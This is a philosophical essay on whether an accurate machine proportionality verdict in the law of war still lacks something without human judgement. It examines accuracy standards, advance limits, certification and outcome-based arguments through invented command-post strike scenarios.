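# Does It Matter That a Machine's Proportionality Verdict Lacks Human Judgement, Even If It Is Accurate?

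## The proportionality rule and the question about machines

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, forbids attacks aimed at civilians, but not every attack that kills them. When civilians are in or near a military target, the proportionality rule requires the attacker to hold back if the expected harm to them would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attack would bring. Someone has to apply this rule before each attack, and their conclusion about whether the expected harm would be excessive is the proportionality verdict.

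Commanders and their staffs have long reached proportionality verdicts. Software now does part of this work in some armed forces, and could conceivably do all of it. Critics of that prospect often conflate two complaints. One is that machines would judge badly. The other is that even a correct machine verdict would lack something because no human had judged the case. Engineers could in principle fix bad judgement, but better engineering cannot settle whether good judgement by a machine would be enough.

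### What the rule requires

The proportionality rule appears in Article 51(5)(b) of the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I). It prohibits any attack that the attacker should expect to kill or injure civilians incidentally, or to damage their property, if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". According to Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who compiled the study of customary law for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the rule is also binding as custom, in civil wars as well as wars between states.

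Applying that wording requires three assessments: how much incidental harm to expect, how much military advantage to anticipate, and whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. Zając (2023), a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, treats these as separate tasks that different people, or a person and a program, could share.

Estimating incidental harm means predicting what a given weapon will do to civilians and civilian property around a target at a given time. For example, an attacker may need to know whether an apartment block will stand if a 2,000-pound bomb destroys the bridge next to it. Zając calls this physics rather than ethics, and armies already use software for it. The estimate is harder when it includes indirect effects. If the same bomb cuts the power to a city for several days, some people will die because they could not call an ambulance,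 and Zając thinks an attacker is morally required to count those deaths.

Military advantage can rarely be expressed as a number. Destroying one tank may be worth little, or a great deal if that tank blocks the road a major offensive needs, so the value of destroying it depends on the commander's plan. The words "concrete and direct" exclude vague hopes, such as the hope that the attack might somehow shorten the war.

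Judging excessiveness means comparing these two unlike things, and there is no formula for it. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, a report on a 2016 meeting of about twenty experts in Quebec, collects examples from military manuals. According to the manuals, bombarding a village because of a single sniper is disproportionate, while an air strike on an ammunition dump is proportionate even though a farmer is ploughing the next field. Gisel remarks that such examples are easy. The manuals give little help with the cases in between, where people disagree even about what it would mean for a verdict to be accurate.

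Because the assessments are separable, "a machine applied the proportionality rule" could describe very different arrangements. A commander can take the harm estimate from an analyst or a program and still make a valid judgement of excessiveness. Zając points out that otherwise most lawyers and ethicists who write about proportionality could not judge any case, since few of them can estimate blast damage. Almost nobody objects to a machine that only estimates the harm. The dispute is about a machine that also decides how much the target is worth and whether that justifies the deaths.

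The attacker must reach the proportionality verdict before the attack, using the information reasonably available at the time. The actual death toll therefore does not determine whether a strike complied with the rule. A strike that kills nobody may have broken it if the attacker should have expected many deaths for little gain. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, an attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, so the verdict may need revising even after planning ends.

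Lawyers usually measure a real verdict against that of the "reasonable commander", an imagined officer who is well informed, acts in good faith and is in the real officer's position. The phrase comes from the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international prosecutor. Gisel recounts that the committee accepted that officers with different training, combat experience and national histories might disagree about close cases, but thought many of them would agree when the harm was clearly disproportionate. The experts in Quebec split over whether the standard is objective or subjective, and one wanted to drop the word "commander", arguing that it belongs to criminal law and should not have entered the general rule.

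The reasonable commander is a hypothetical officer used as a standard for judging decisions. We can compare a machine's verdict, like a lieutenant's, with what such an officer could have concluded. A match would show that the verdict fell within the range of reasonable ones, but not whether a real person had to reach it.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and human judgement

One of the two technologies in this debate is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action after a person has activated it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses roughly that definition, as does a study of the same name by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Sensors trigger the strike when something nearby fits a stored profile, such as the radar signature of a type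 of vehicle. The definition includes crude technology such as landmines.

A decision-support system does not carry out attacks itself, but combines sources such as satellite images, sensor readings and mobile phone signals to give estimates or recommendations to a person who formally decides. According to the ICRC's 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, computers in some states already help to estimate civilian casualties, and commanders treat the result as one source of information among others.

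Human judgement can be present when a weapon is autonomous and missing when a person uses a decision-support system. Human judgement here means a person's own weighing of the considerations in a particular case. The user of an autonomous weapon may have done that weighing in advance. Zając proposes, among other arrangements, a targeted strike in which a commander reaches the proportionality verdict hours or even days before the weapon acts on it. If nothing relevant changes in the meantime, a person has judged the case, even though no person picks the moment of attack.

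An officer who approves whatever the screen recommends is in the opposite position. The log will record a human decision, but nobody has judged whether the attack is proportionate. The ICRC calls such an officer a "human rubber stamp" and links the danger to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is worse under stress. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes the stronger claim that decision support can degrade the judgement it is supposed to assist. How often this happens is an empirical question, but whatever the answer, a person's presence or approval is not evidence of human judgement.

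One objection to drawing the line at the particular case comes from *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, in which the legal scholar Heller attacks the usual complaints about such weapons. Heller argues that the machine decides nothing, because people choose which kinds of persons and objects it will strike, so when it kills, people have decided to kill. This seems true as far as it goes. But choosing a type of target is different from weighing the military value of a particular target against the harm to people nearby, and the question is whether that difference matters.

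### A strike on a command post

An invented case helps isolate the question. An army has located an enemy command post in a town and is considering a strike. The best available estimate of civilian deaths is as follows.

| Civilians killed | Chance | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.0 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0 |

The expected number of deaths is therefore 1.9. A careful judge would look at the whole table, because the strike cannot kill 1.9 people and the average does not show the one-in-ten chance of many more deaths.

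In one version of the case, a commander studies the estimate, considers what losing the command post would do to the enemy, and concludes that the expected harm is not excessive. In the other, a machine receives the same information and "concludes" the same (meaning only that it produces this output, which implies nothing about understanding), and the strike goes ahead without anyone weighing the case. The weapon, the aim point, the timing and the risk to every person in the town are identical. Suppose too that the verdict is correct, whatever that involves.

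The two cases could still differ in several ways. The commander looked at the one-in-ten chance of killing ten people and accepted it. He or she could have refused, even after finding that the rule permitted the strike, and can later explain the decision to a court or a bereaved family. In the machine's case, people designed the system, bought it and switched it on. Each may have plenty to explain, but perhaps none of them can give their own reasons for thinking that this strike was worth these risks.

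A third version, in which an officer glances at the machine's verdict and confirms it, is a useful check. Someone who thinks human judgement is what counts should class this strike with the machine's, while someone who mainly wants a person to blame might class it with the commander's.

The case is artificial because it is designed to exclude the machine's reliability. Agreement over one strike is no evidence about the next thousand, so someone who cares only about results could sensibly prefer commanders in general while seeing no reason to prefer either of these two strikes. When the verdict, the strike and the risks are all the same, any remaining difference must come from something other than the harm done.

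### Four ways in which it might matter

People who say that the missing human judgement "matters" may mean at least four things.

- The machine's strike is wrong. Whoever let it go ahead ought not to have done so, although the commander's identical strike was permissible.
- The strike is permissible, but the people it harms are wronged. This is less odd than it sounds. A doctor who breaks a promise to a friend in order to treat an accident victim does the right thing and still owes the friend an apology.
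- The decision lacks legitimate authority. If a court clerk passed exactly the sentence that the judge would have passed, the prisoner could object without disputing a single day of it.
- The strike is unlawful, because the law reserves the decision, or some part of it, to human beings.

These questions can have different answers. The law might require human judgement only because that rule is easy to enforce, and breaking it then need not wrong the people who are bombed. The law might also permit something that does wrong them, and the proper authority can make a terrible decision.

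Writers do not always make clear which of the four they mean. Heller quotes Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, who held that a machine, even one more accurate than a human, "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force in a particular case, and that a person must decide afresh each time. This objection does not depend on the machine's results. It could mean that the strike is wrong, or that its victims have a complaint even where it is justified. Evidence that machines protect civilians better would count heavily against a ban based on the first claim but much less against one based on the second, because one can wrong people while doing what is best overall.

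Reasons for human judgement can also differ in strength. A pro tanto reason always counts, but other reasons can outweigh it. A decisive reason settles what one ought to do, all things considered. Suppose there is a pro tanto reason to have a person judge each case. In the command-post case the risks are equal, so nothing competes with that reason, and even a weak one would be enough to favour the commander. The case can therefore test whether human judgement counts at all, but not how much it counts. If waiting for the commander would instead raise the expected deaths from 1.9 to 2.5 because the streets are filling up, a weak reason would be outweighed. A strong one might not be, but its defender would then have to explain to the people in those streets why they should bear the extra risk.

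Adil Haque, whom Zając quotes, argues that attackers should presume that harming civilians is wrong unless they have "decisive reason to believe that they are justified". By that standard, attackers should not carry out an attack whose proportionality is in doubt, whether a human or a machine assessed it. The law, as Zając describes it, allows such attacks.

### The competing answers

The main positions on the command-post case are these.

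- On the outcome-based view the two strikes are morally alike, and an army should use whichever way of deciding protects civilians better for a given military gain.
- According to the dignity objection, letting a machine settle whether people live or die wrongs them even if the result is right.
- A third view puts the loss in judgement itself, because a machine cannot act for the reasons that would justify a killing, or hold back out of mercy from one that the rule allows.
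- Others care most about answerability, and want there to be a person whom the survivors can ask for the reasons, whether or not the decision was a mistake.
- Lawyers are divided between reading the law of war as a limit on effects, which any mix of humans and machines may respect, and reading it as a demand that humans make the judgements, with a middle position, as Boulanin and colleagues describe it, on which humans keep the responsibility but may rely on machines where that reduces harm.

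States have not settled the legal disagreement by treaty. At United Nations talks in November 2026, they agreed to hold more talks (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026) but did not decide whether any future rules would be binding.

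## What it means for a proportionality verdict to be accurate

In the command-post case, the machine's verdict was correct by assumption. There are at least four standards of correctness, and a verdict can meet one and fail another. It could forecast the harm well, lead to a good result, match what a reasonable commander would decide, or be morally true.

### Four standards of accuracy

A forecast is well calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so the outcome of a single strike cannot show whether the table of risks for the command post is well calibrated. If it is, and an army carried out 200 strikes with those same risks, we would expect about 120 strikes to kill nobody, 60 to kill three people each and 20 to kill ten each, for a total of about 380 deaths.

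A calibrated forecast can still leave out what a commander most needs to know. Suppose half of the 200 strikes took place at night, when the streets were empty, and all 380 deaths came from the daytime half. The forecasts were right on average, but the expected toll of each daytime strike was 3.8 deaths, twice the figure the commander was given.

A forecast of harm is also only part of a verdict. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British Ministry of Defence estimated that an air campaign would kill around 150 civilians and injure 500, and that street fighting in Basra could cause another 200 to 2,000 casualties. Van den Boogaard (2019) discusses these figures in *Proportionality in international humanitarian law* and remarks that an estimate of civilian harm is worthless until someone weighs it against the military gain.

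Whether a verdict matches what then happened is a different standard. Suppose the commander orders the strike and ten civilians die. The forecast gave that outcome a one-in-ten chance and the commander accepted the risk for good reasons, so the deaths do not show that the verdict was unsound. Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, describes such cases with a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An attack can be proportionate relative to the evidence the commander had but disproportionate relative to the facts. In Chapa's example, a commander chooses a plan expected to kill ten civilians over one expected to kill a hundred, but the two estimates turn out to be reversed for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

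Under the legal rule, the verdict depends on the evidence, so van den Boogaard treats the result of an attack as relevant to the verdict only if events went as the attacker expected, and warns that knowing the result makes it hard to assess the verdict fairly. Results are also an incomplete test, because investigators can count the dead but cannot observe what the enemy would have done with the command post if it had survived. Someone must still judge whether ten deaths were too many for the gain from destroying it.

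Better evidence can improve outcomes, though. Chapa argues that better predictions lead commanders to choose less harmful attacks, and that armed forces therefore have a duty to improve them. Suppose the one-in-ten chance of ten deaths is the chance that a clinic beside the command post is full, and that a drone could check. If the clinic is empty, the expected number of deaths falls from 1.9 to 1.0. If it is full, the commander can wait. A machine might do such checks much better than a person, which would improve its results without making it any better at deciding what the command post is worth.

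Lawyers usually judge a proportionality verdict by whether it agrees with that of a reasonable commander. *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (Winter, 2018) quotes the version of this standard in the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Galić* judgment, which refers to a reasonably well-informed "person" rather than a commander.

This test may have more than one right answer. Van den Boogaard grades expected harm and anticipated advantage on a five-step scale from "marginal" to "massive", and argues that when the two roughly balance, reasonable commanders can disagree without breaking the rule. If they roughly balance for the command post, a commander could strike or refuse and still meet the standard, and a machine could meet it with either answer.

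Testing a machine this way would be difficult, because the reasonable commander is imaginary and there are no verdicts to compare with the machine's. Real commanders' verdicts could be used instead, but states keep them classified, partly so that enemies cannot predict their operations and partly to avoid compensation claims. ICRAC, a group of experts who want limits on military robots, says in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* that commanders themselves have little to go on beyond examples and precedents, which programmers could put in a database. Zając doubts that lawyers and ethicists could supply enough properly solved cases. Zając also cites claims that commanders overrate the advantage of moves they favour and value their own troops above civilians, so a machine that faithfully copied real commanders might be a poor match for reasonable ones. Experiments can measure how widely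 experts disagree about the same case.

The remaining standard is moral truth, since harm may be excessive or not regardless of what the officers of the day would say. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Zając quotes, holds that a state must weigh its soldiers' lives and those of enemy civilians roughly equally. Zając applies this to an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men and fired missiles at a house that he knew contained a mother and child, killing both. If the wounded men would otherwise have died, Hurka's view permits the attack. It would have forbidden the same attack on a house containing two mothers with two children each. Zając calls the legal standard quite permissive compared with what ethics may require. If that is right, every reasonable commander could agree with a verdict that is false, and testing it against commanders' opinions would not reveal the error.

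### Comparing lives with military advantage

Commanders and moral philosophers must compare civilian lives with military advantage, which have no common unit. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable. This problem is separate from vagueness, since "excessive" would lack a precise threshold even if lives and advantage could be measured in the same unit. Incommensurable goods can still sometimes be compared. Zając observes that people might disagree over whether saving Notre-Dame cathedral was worth one life or ten, while a thousand seems clearly too many.

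Grading the two sides does not remove the difficulty. J. D. Wright, whom van den Boogaard quotes, suggested that two to four expected civilian casualties might count as "moderate" and five or more as "substantial". The command post's average of 1.9 deaths falls just short of moderate, but there is a one-in-ten chance of a substantial toll, and someone has to choose which figure to grade. Zając objects that with such scales people end up arguing about the meaning of "moderate" instead of "excessive".

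Winter proposes that staff measure harm and military advantage in a common unit, with harm expressed in lives lost and injuries inflicted, and advantage in lives saved and injuries prevented. Winter draws the details from the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who listed features of pleasures and pains that affect how much they count, such as how long they last, how certain they are and how many people they reach. People would set all the values before deploying the weapon, and the machine would do the calculation.

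To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the command post is coordinating an attack that will kill eight of the army's soldiers unless the strike disrupts it. The table gives the result for three estimates of the strike's chance of success, first counting all lives equally and then counting each civilian life as three soldiers' lives.

| Chance of stopping the attack | Expected soldiers saved | Expected civilian deaths | All lives equal | One civilian counts as three soldiers |
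|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 | 1.9 | Strike | Strike |
| 50% | 4.0 | 1.9 | Strike | Hold fire |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.9 | Hold fire | Hold fire |

With equal weights, the answer changes at a chance of success of about 24%, and with the heavier weight, at about 71%. The chance of success is a prediction that staff can get wrong, while the weight is a moral choice that someone still has to make after both sides of the sum are expressed in lives. Winter accepts this and hopes that states would agree to give civilian harm extra weight.

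A constant exchange rate between military gain and civilian harm may not fit the rule. Van den Boogaard argues that a marginal military gain will usually not justify even marginal civilian harm, because such a small gain is unlikely to be "concrete and direct".

*Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (van den Boogaard, 2015), which Heller quotes against a later version of Winter's proposal, raises a more basic objection. The things to be compared are often dissimilar, as when an attack would destroy both vital civilian infrastructure and a single tank with four soldiers. Killing four enemy soldiers does not save four people, or any other definite number. Staff could try to estimate how many people the tank would have killed and how many will die without the infrastructure, but Zając notes that commanders can seldom say how many lives an attack will save. Such estimates would also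 leave out the harm to people who survive but lose their homes.

Winter's method therefore seems usable where the advantage is protecting particular people, as in the invented attack on eight soldiers. In other cases, the staff would have to make up the number that determines the verdict. Heller replies that human soldiers face the same problem and that there is no reason to think they handle it better. This is a fair answer to anyone who holds machines to a higher standard than officers, but it does not establish what either's verdict would have to match to be accurate.

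Accuracy also depends on how much of an operation one counts, because a machine could judge each strike correctly and still misjudge the attack as a whole. Van den Boogaard (2016), in a post also titled *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a swarm of armed drones attacking moving military targets in a city. Each strike is proportionate on its own, but together they could start fires and cut off every escape route, making the total harm excessive. Once one drone has achieved the aim of the operation, the other strikes also bring less military advantage.

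### Limits set in advance

Zając's proposals are meant to avoid relying on the machine for the hard comparison in a proportionality judgement. In 2023, Zając thought that software well short of human intelligence could not make this comparison. Forecasts about AI quickly become outdated, but the proposals would work even if this one is wrong.

The most cautious option is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, as in much naval and air combat, or to forbid them any attack that would do more than negligible harm to civilians. A commander then judges that there is nothing to weigh. Under such an order, the machine would not attack the command post, because it is in a town. Where communications allow, a weapon could instead send its harm estimate to a commander and wait for a verdict, so a person judges each attack.

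Another route is for the commander to reach a verdict before a targeted strike. The commander might decide that the command post is worth up to two expected deaths. The machine would then strike at an estimate of 1.9 and hold fire at 2.5. This judgement can go out of date. Zając says a rail link that matters today will probably matter tomorrow, but a building can stop being central to the enemy's defence within an hour. While the commander's judgement is still current, the machine contributes only an estimate of the expected deaths. Human pilots already fly strikes under similar preset limits.

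The most disputed route is the "price tag". Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths they would accept to destroy, for example, a typical tank on a given stretch of the front. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso objects that this trivialises the assessment by making it merely quantitative, and cites Louise Doswald-Beck's remark that nobody can say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that nobody could defend an exact figure such as 241, but thinks most reasonable people would accept that killing one civilian to destroy a tank is usually not excessive and that killing a hundred nearly always is. On this view, an army could set its limit with such cases in mind.

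Zając adds that the machine would not count any special tactical value a tank might have, so it would tend to hold fire more often than a person. An abandoned tank is an exception, because the machine might not recognise that it is abandoned and could kill civilians for almost no military gain. Commanders would have to allow for how often that happens. Zając sees nothing inhuman in relying on a rule that thoughtful people drew up beforehand, and health officials did much the same when they set priorities for COVID vaccines.

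Every value in a price-tag strike comes from a person, but nobody has weighed this tank against the people in the house next to it. The officers have only judged a type of target under the conditions they expected. This particular strike therefore lacks human judgement as defined here, and belongs with the machine's version of the command-post case. The machine can be accurate in the modest sense that it measured the harm well and kept to the limit, but whether the limit was right is a question about the officers' judgement.

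### Does judging set the values?

In a passage that Heller quotes, Peter Asaro, who argued in 2012 for banning autonomous weapons, denies that the values of civilian lives, combatants' lives and military objectives are fixed. He writes that they are in some ways "set by the very moral determinations that go into making proportionality judgements". This claim calls into question whether a machine's verdict can be accurate at all.

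Asaro's claim could mean only that the values depend on circumstances. Many writers would agree, and *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* (Martin, 2025) still describes the rule as demanding complex and contextual judgement. But a value that depends on circumstances can still have a correct level in each case, and a machine with enough information might find it. On this reading, Asaro has given a reason to expect machines to make errors but has not shown that the values have no correct level.

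The stronger reading is that the weighing helps to create the values. When a jury awards damages for the loss of a leg, no sum is correct until the jury settles on one, which it has the authority to do. If proportionality works like this, there is no fact about whether the harm is excessive until a person has weighed the command post against the people around it. A machine could predict what a commander would decide, but there would be no independent answer for it to match.

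Some verdicts are plainly wrong whoever reaches them. A commander who sincerely concludes that destroying one ordinary tank is worth a hundred civilian lives is mistaken. Commanders can also look back and think they got the balance wrong even on what they knew at the time, which would be hard to understand if their own weighing had determined what was proportionate. Zając says that without some clear judgements of this kind, the whole practice of assessing proportionality would collapse.

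I think this defeats the claim that judging entirely sets the values. But Asaro qualified the claim with "in some ways", and the jury comparison also allows for limits, since a jury would be wrong to award one pound for the leg, or a billion. Judging might set the values only within van den Boogaard's zone of reasonable disagreement, where no fact prior to the judgement favours one answer.

Defenders of machines can accept this and say that a range of permissible answers is enough. An officer complies with the rule by staying within the range, so it would be odd to require a machine to find a single correct answer. This seems right to me as an account of what counts as a lawful balance.

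Staying within the range still leaves many decisions open. Imagine a hundred strikes like the one on the command post, all of them inside the zone. A machine that always struck would kill 190 civilians on average, while a commander who refused half of the strikes would kill 95. Every verdict from both would fall within the range, so the difference of 95 lives comes from a choice that accuracy does not determine. Someone may have made that choice for the machine when setting its limits, or it may have emerged from training data without anyone noticing.

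Adil Haque's presumption against doubtful attacks would remove much of this freedom, because it would rule out attacks in close cases. A machine would then only need to recognise clearly proportionate attacks, although the boundary between clear and doubtful cases is also vague.

### What "even if it is accurate" concedes

Someone who says that a machine's verdict lacks human judgement "even if it is accurate" may be conceding very little. If accuracy means a well-calibrated forecast, nobody has yet decided whether the forecast harm is excessive. If it means that the verdict matches what happens, nobody can know before the attack that the verdict is accurate. A good record over many strikes would be a reason to rely on the machine, but any one of its verdicts could still have been unsound and turned out well by luck.

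Defining accuracy as agreement with a reasonable commander is more useful, because people could at least try to test for it. Granting that a verdict is accurate then means granting that no competent officer could call it unreasonable. In a close case, however, the same would have been true of the opposite verdict, so the objector can still ask who chose between them.

If accuracy means matching the moral truth, an objector who grants that a verdict of proportionality is accurate makes the largest possible concession, that the harm really is not excessive. Anyone who still objects has to find the fault outside the balance of harm and advantage, perhaps in how the decision treats the people at risk or in who had the authority to make it. On the stronger reading of Asaro, nobody can make this concession in close cases, because there is no truth about the balance until a person has judged it.

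## The case for judging by outcomes

On the outcome-based view, a proportionality verdict has no fault if it gets the balance of harm and advantage right. Most defenders of machines also expect them to reach better verdicts than people over many strikes, so keeping human judgement would mean more wrong verdicts.

The argument for judging by outcomes starts from the purpose of the proportionality rule, which is to limit how much civilians suffer for a given military gain. If one method of reaching verdicts leaves fewer civilians dead for the same gain, it serves that purpose better. On this view, an army that insists on the method that leaves more dead must justify the deaths it could have avoided. Trabucco and Heller write in *Beyond the Ban* that banning weapons which obeyed the law better than soldiers would be "a deliberate decision to prefer more death to less death".

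The condition "for the same gain" is necessary because a machine that refused every strike would kill nobody but be useless to the army. The argument shows only that anyone who insists on human judgement needs a reason strong enough to outweigh the deaths. It does not settle whether such a reason exists.

### Arkin, Strawser and the risk to soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made an early version of this case. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, summarise it as the claim that armies may deploy robots so long as fewer lives are lost than when humans fight.

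Trabucco and Heller list Arkin's reasons for optimism. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait for more information where a frightened soldier would shoot. It does not feel hatred or exhaustion, or ignore evidence that conflicts with what it expected to see. Arkin also expected robots to have sharper senses than people, to combine more information faster and, in mixed teams, to report the crimes of human soldiers. Most of these advantages concern getting the facts right and staying calm, and none of them explains how a machine would judge the military value of a command post.

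The philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk concerns the attacker's own side. As Heller quotes it, it is wrong to order someone to take potentially lethal risks that a good action does not require. Strawser derives a duty to fight remotely where possible from this principle. But an officer who reaches proportionality verdicts in a distant headquarters may be in no danger, so an army can satisfy the principle by replacing the pilot and keeping the officer. Strawser seems to want roughly this arrangement. In UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, Strawser rejects the suggestion that drones would be better if they could attack without human support, and says, "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible."

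*The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* extends the argument to the psychological and moral risks that soldiers run. These risks also apply to the officer in the headquarters, who may have to live with having approved a strike that killed ten people. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* criticises an American directive for never mentioning the moral imperative to use such weapons to protect US troops or make military success more likely. These outcomes are all distinct from protecting civilians, and a weapon could achieve them while reaching worse proportionality verdicts. The rest of this section considers only the version of the argument that counts civilian lives.

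### Comparing machines with real soldiers

Heller argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier, who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Real soldiers are often tired, frightened or furious, and Heller collects extensive psychological research on how this affects their decisions.

In one study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. Under simulated combat stress, experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs were more mentally impaired than people who are drunk. In another experiment, anxious police officers shot at surrendering suspects almost one time in five. Another study found that angry American soldiers were more likely than others to hit and kick non-combatants.

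People are also prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence for what one already believes. In 2021, an American drone strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the general who investigated it blamed this bias. The military expected a suicide attack in that place from a car of the same make and model as the one it targeted, and the drone's operators ignored signs that they had the wrong car. Heller doubts that training can do much about such errors. When trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in a simulation, the experienced ones showed the same biases as the novices.

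This is good evidence against the ideal soldier, but much of it concerns a task other than judging proportionality. Deciding in a second whether someone is holding a gun is a matter of distinction, the separate rule against attacking civilians. The officer considering the command post has two hours to decide. In the 2021 case, the military had time, but its mistake was about who was in the car. By the general's account, nobody weighed ten civilian deaths against the military advantage and found them acceptable. Software that identified the people correctly might have prevented the strike and still left the weighing to an officer.

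Trabucco and Heller say that nobody has yet systematically compared machines with soldiers. They propose that researchers list the mental tasks a rule requires, measure how well machines and soldiers perform each one, estimate how far each could improve, and then identify the situations in which one does better than the other. Their examples are again about distinction. In one, American soldiers in Afghanistan mistook women cutting grass for armed men and their sickles for guns, killing one and injuring four. A machine might well recognise a sickle more reliably. To extend the method to proportionality, researchers would have to score judgements of what a target is worth, and there is no agreed standard for doing so.

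Heller concedes part of this, quoting the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who thought machines were unlikely to be able to assess military advantage "in the near future". Schmitt wrote that in 2013, so it is weak evidence about machines in 2026. Heller also accepts that harm and advantage do not always have a common unit, which better technology would not change.

Heller replies that humans are no better at this, and also points out that some cases are easy. If the target is someone as important as Osama bin Laden, only massive civilian harm would be excessive. Heller also expects autonomous weapons to be more precise, which would leave less harm to weigh. In the extreme case, a tiny drone kills one person with three grams of explosive and endangers nobody else. But a commander could order the same strike with the same drone, so its precision is a reason to use it whether a human or a machine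 reaches the verdict.

### Certification before use

Many critics want every autonomous weapon to be under meaningful human control. Heller takes the usual version to require that a person understands the target area, has time to deliberate about the attack and its proportionality, and can stop it. Heller objects that this puts the person back under the pressures that make soldiers unreliable, and adds new ones. People who supervise machines may trust them too much or too little. They cannot stay alert for hours, and they make mistakes when they switch suddenly from watching to deciding. They will also be too slow to supervise swarms of weapons.

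Heller therefore favours what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before a battle, people choose a lawful target or class of targets and check that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers would. They have time to think, argue with colleagues and review the weapon's past performance. The weapon then acts without anyone approving each attack.

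Certification keeps human judgement but moves it to an earlier stage, where it applies to a type of attack, much like the "price tag" that sets how many civilian deaths a typical tank is worth. A tired officer may misjudge one strike and get the next one right, while a certified machine with a badly chosen limit will give the wrong verdict on every similar strike until someone notices. But engineers can correct that limit once for all later strikes, and nobody can do the same for an officer's tiredness.

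Heller's argument for certification is strong where decisions are rushed, but weaker where an officer can weigh a particular strike in advance, calmly and with colleagues. The commander who decides in the morning that the command post is worth up to two expected deaths has most of the advantages Heller claims for certification, and has also judged that particular strike.

Certifying proportionality verdicts is also difficult because few cases have an established correct answer. Testers could use clear cases, but then the certificate would cover only easy ones. They could instead use the opinions of a panel of officers, but then the test would measure only how well the machine agrees with those officers.

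### A thousand proposed strikes

Suppose these problems have been solved and an army knows how well its officers and its machine perform. Its staff propose 1,000 strikes, of which 200 are disproportionate. The officers wrongly approve 30 of those 200, and the machine 10. Each wrongly approved strike kills five civilians. Both approve all 800 proportionate strikes, so neither gains an advantage from excessive caution.

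The human reviewers' errors kill 150 people and the machine's kill 50. Keeping human judgement therefore results in 100 more deaths. The 20 extra strikes that the humans approve also do some damage to the enemy, but by assumption that gain is too small to justify the harm.

On average, there is one extra death for every ten cases that a person judges instead of the machine. Someone who wants to keep the human reviewers has to think that human judgement in ten cases is worth a death. The table shows how this rate varies with the machine's record if the humans' record stays the same.

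| Strikes the machine wrongly approves | Lives lost by keeping human reviewers | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 life per 7 verdicts (approximately) |
| 10 | 100 | 1 life per 10 verdicts |
| 20 | 50 | 1 life per 20 verdicts |
| 28 | 10 | 1 life per 100 verdicts |
| 30 | 0 | none |

Someone who thinks human judgement is worth one life per 100 verdicts should use the machine if it makes fewer than 28 errors, be indifferent at 28, and prefer the officers if it makes more than 28. Someone who thinks human judgement is worth nothing should use the machine whenever it makes fewer than 30 errors.

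A few critics would keep the officers however many lives machines would save. Heller admits there is no way to refute them, because they reject the premise that saving lives could settle the matter. Others are less firm when many lives are at stake. Heller quotes Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, who accepts that there would be "a strong consequentialist case" for machines that killed fewer non-combatants than human troops. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who also have moral objections to such weapons, allow that cutting civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 might override them. For these critics, human judgement provides a pro tanto reason to keep the officers, and the dispute is about how much weight that reason has.

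The last row of the table is the case in the title, where the machine is accurate and people would have done no worse. Choosing people would not lead to more deaths, so the argument from lives saved gives no reason to choose the machine. As with the command post, a weak reason for human judgement would be enough, unless the machine had some other advantage, such as being cheaper.

A defender of machines needs a different premise to conclude that human judgement does not matter here, namely that only outcomes count. The example of the 100 lives does not support that premise, because human judgement can be outweighed by lives and still have some value.

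An accurate machine can also belong in the first row. If it never approves a disproportionate strike and the officers still approve 30, requiring the officers to decide leads to 150 more deaths. The phrase "even if it is accurate" therefore covers both the case in which the outcome-based argument is strongest and the case in which it gives no reason to prefer either the machine or the officers. Which case applies depends on how well the officers judge proportionality.

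### Justifying a better average to one person

The machine's 10 errors may not all be among the humans' 30. Officers wrongly approve 15% of the disproportionate strikes, so if the two kinds of error are unrelated, they would on average have approved only 1.5 of the machine's 10 and refused the other 8.5. With the machine, about 43 people would then die who would have lived under human review, and about 143 others would be saved.

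One of the 43 could object that saving strangers elsewhere does not justify their own death. Someone who simply adds up lives can reply that the 143 would have had the same complaint about human review, and that there are more of them. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the objector no reason of their own to accept the machine.

Simpson and Müller reply by asking what risk each person faced before anyone knew who would be killed, rather than by adding up lives. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves 11 by almost eliminating the risk for 19 million people while raising it fivefold for the remaining million. The second policy saves more lives but cannot be justified to that million.

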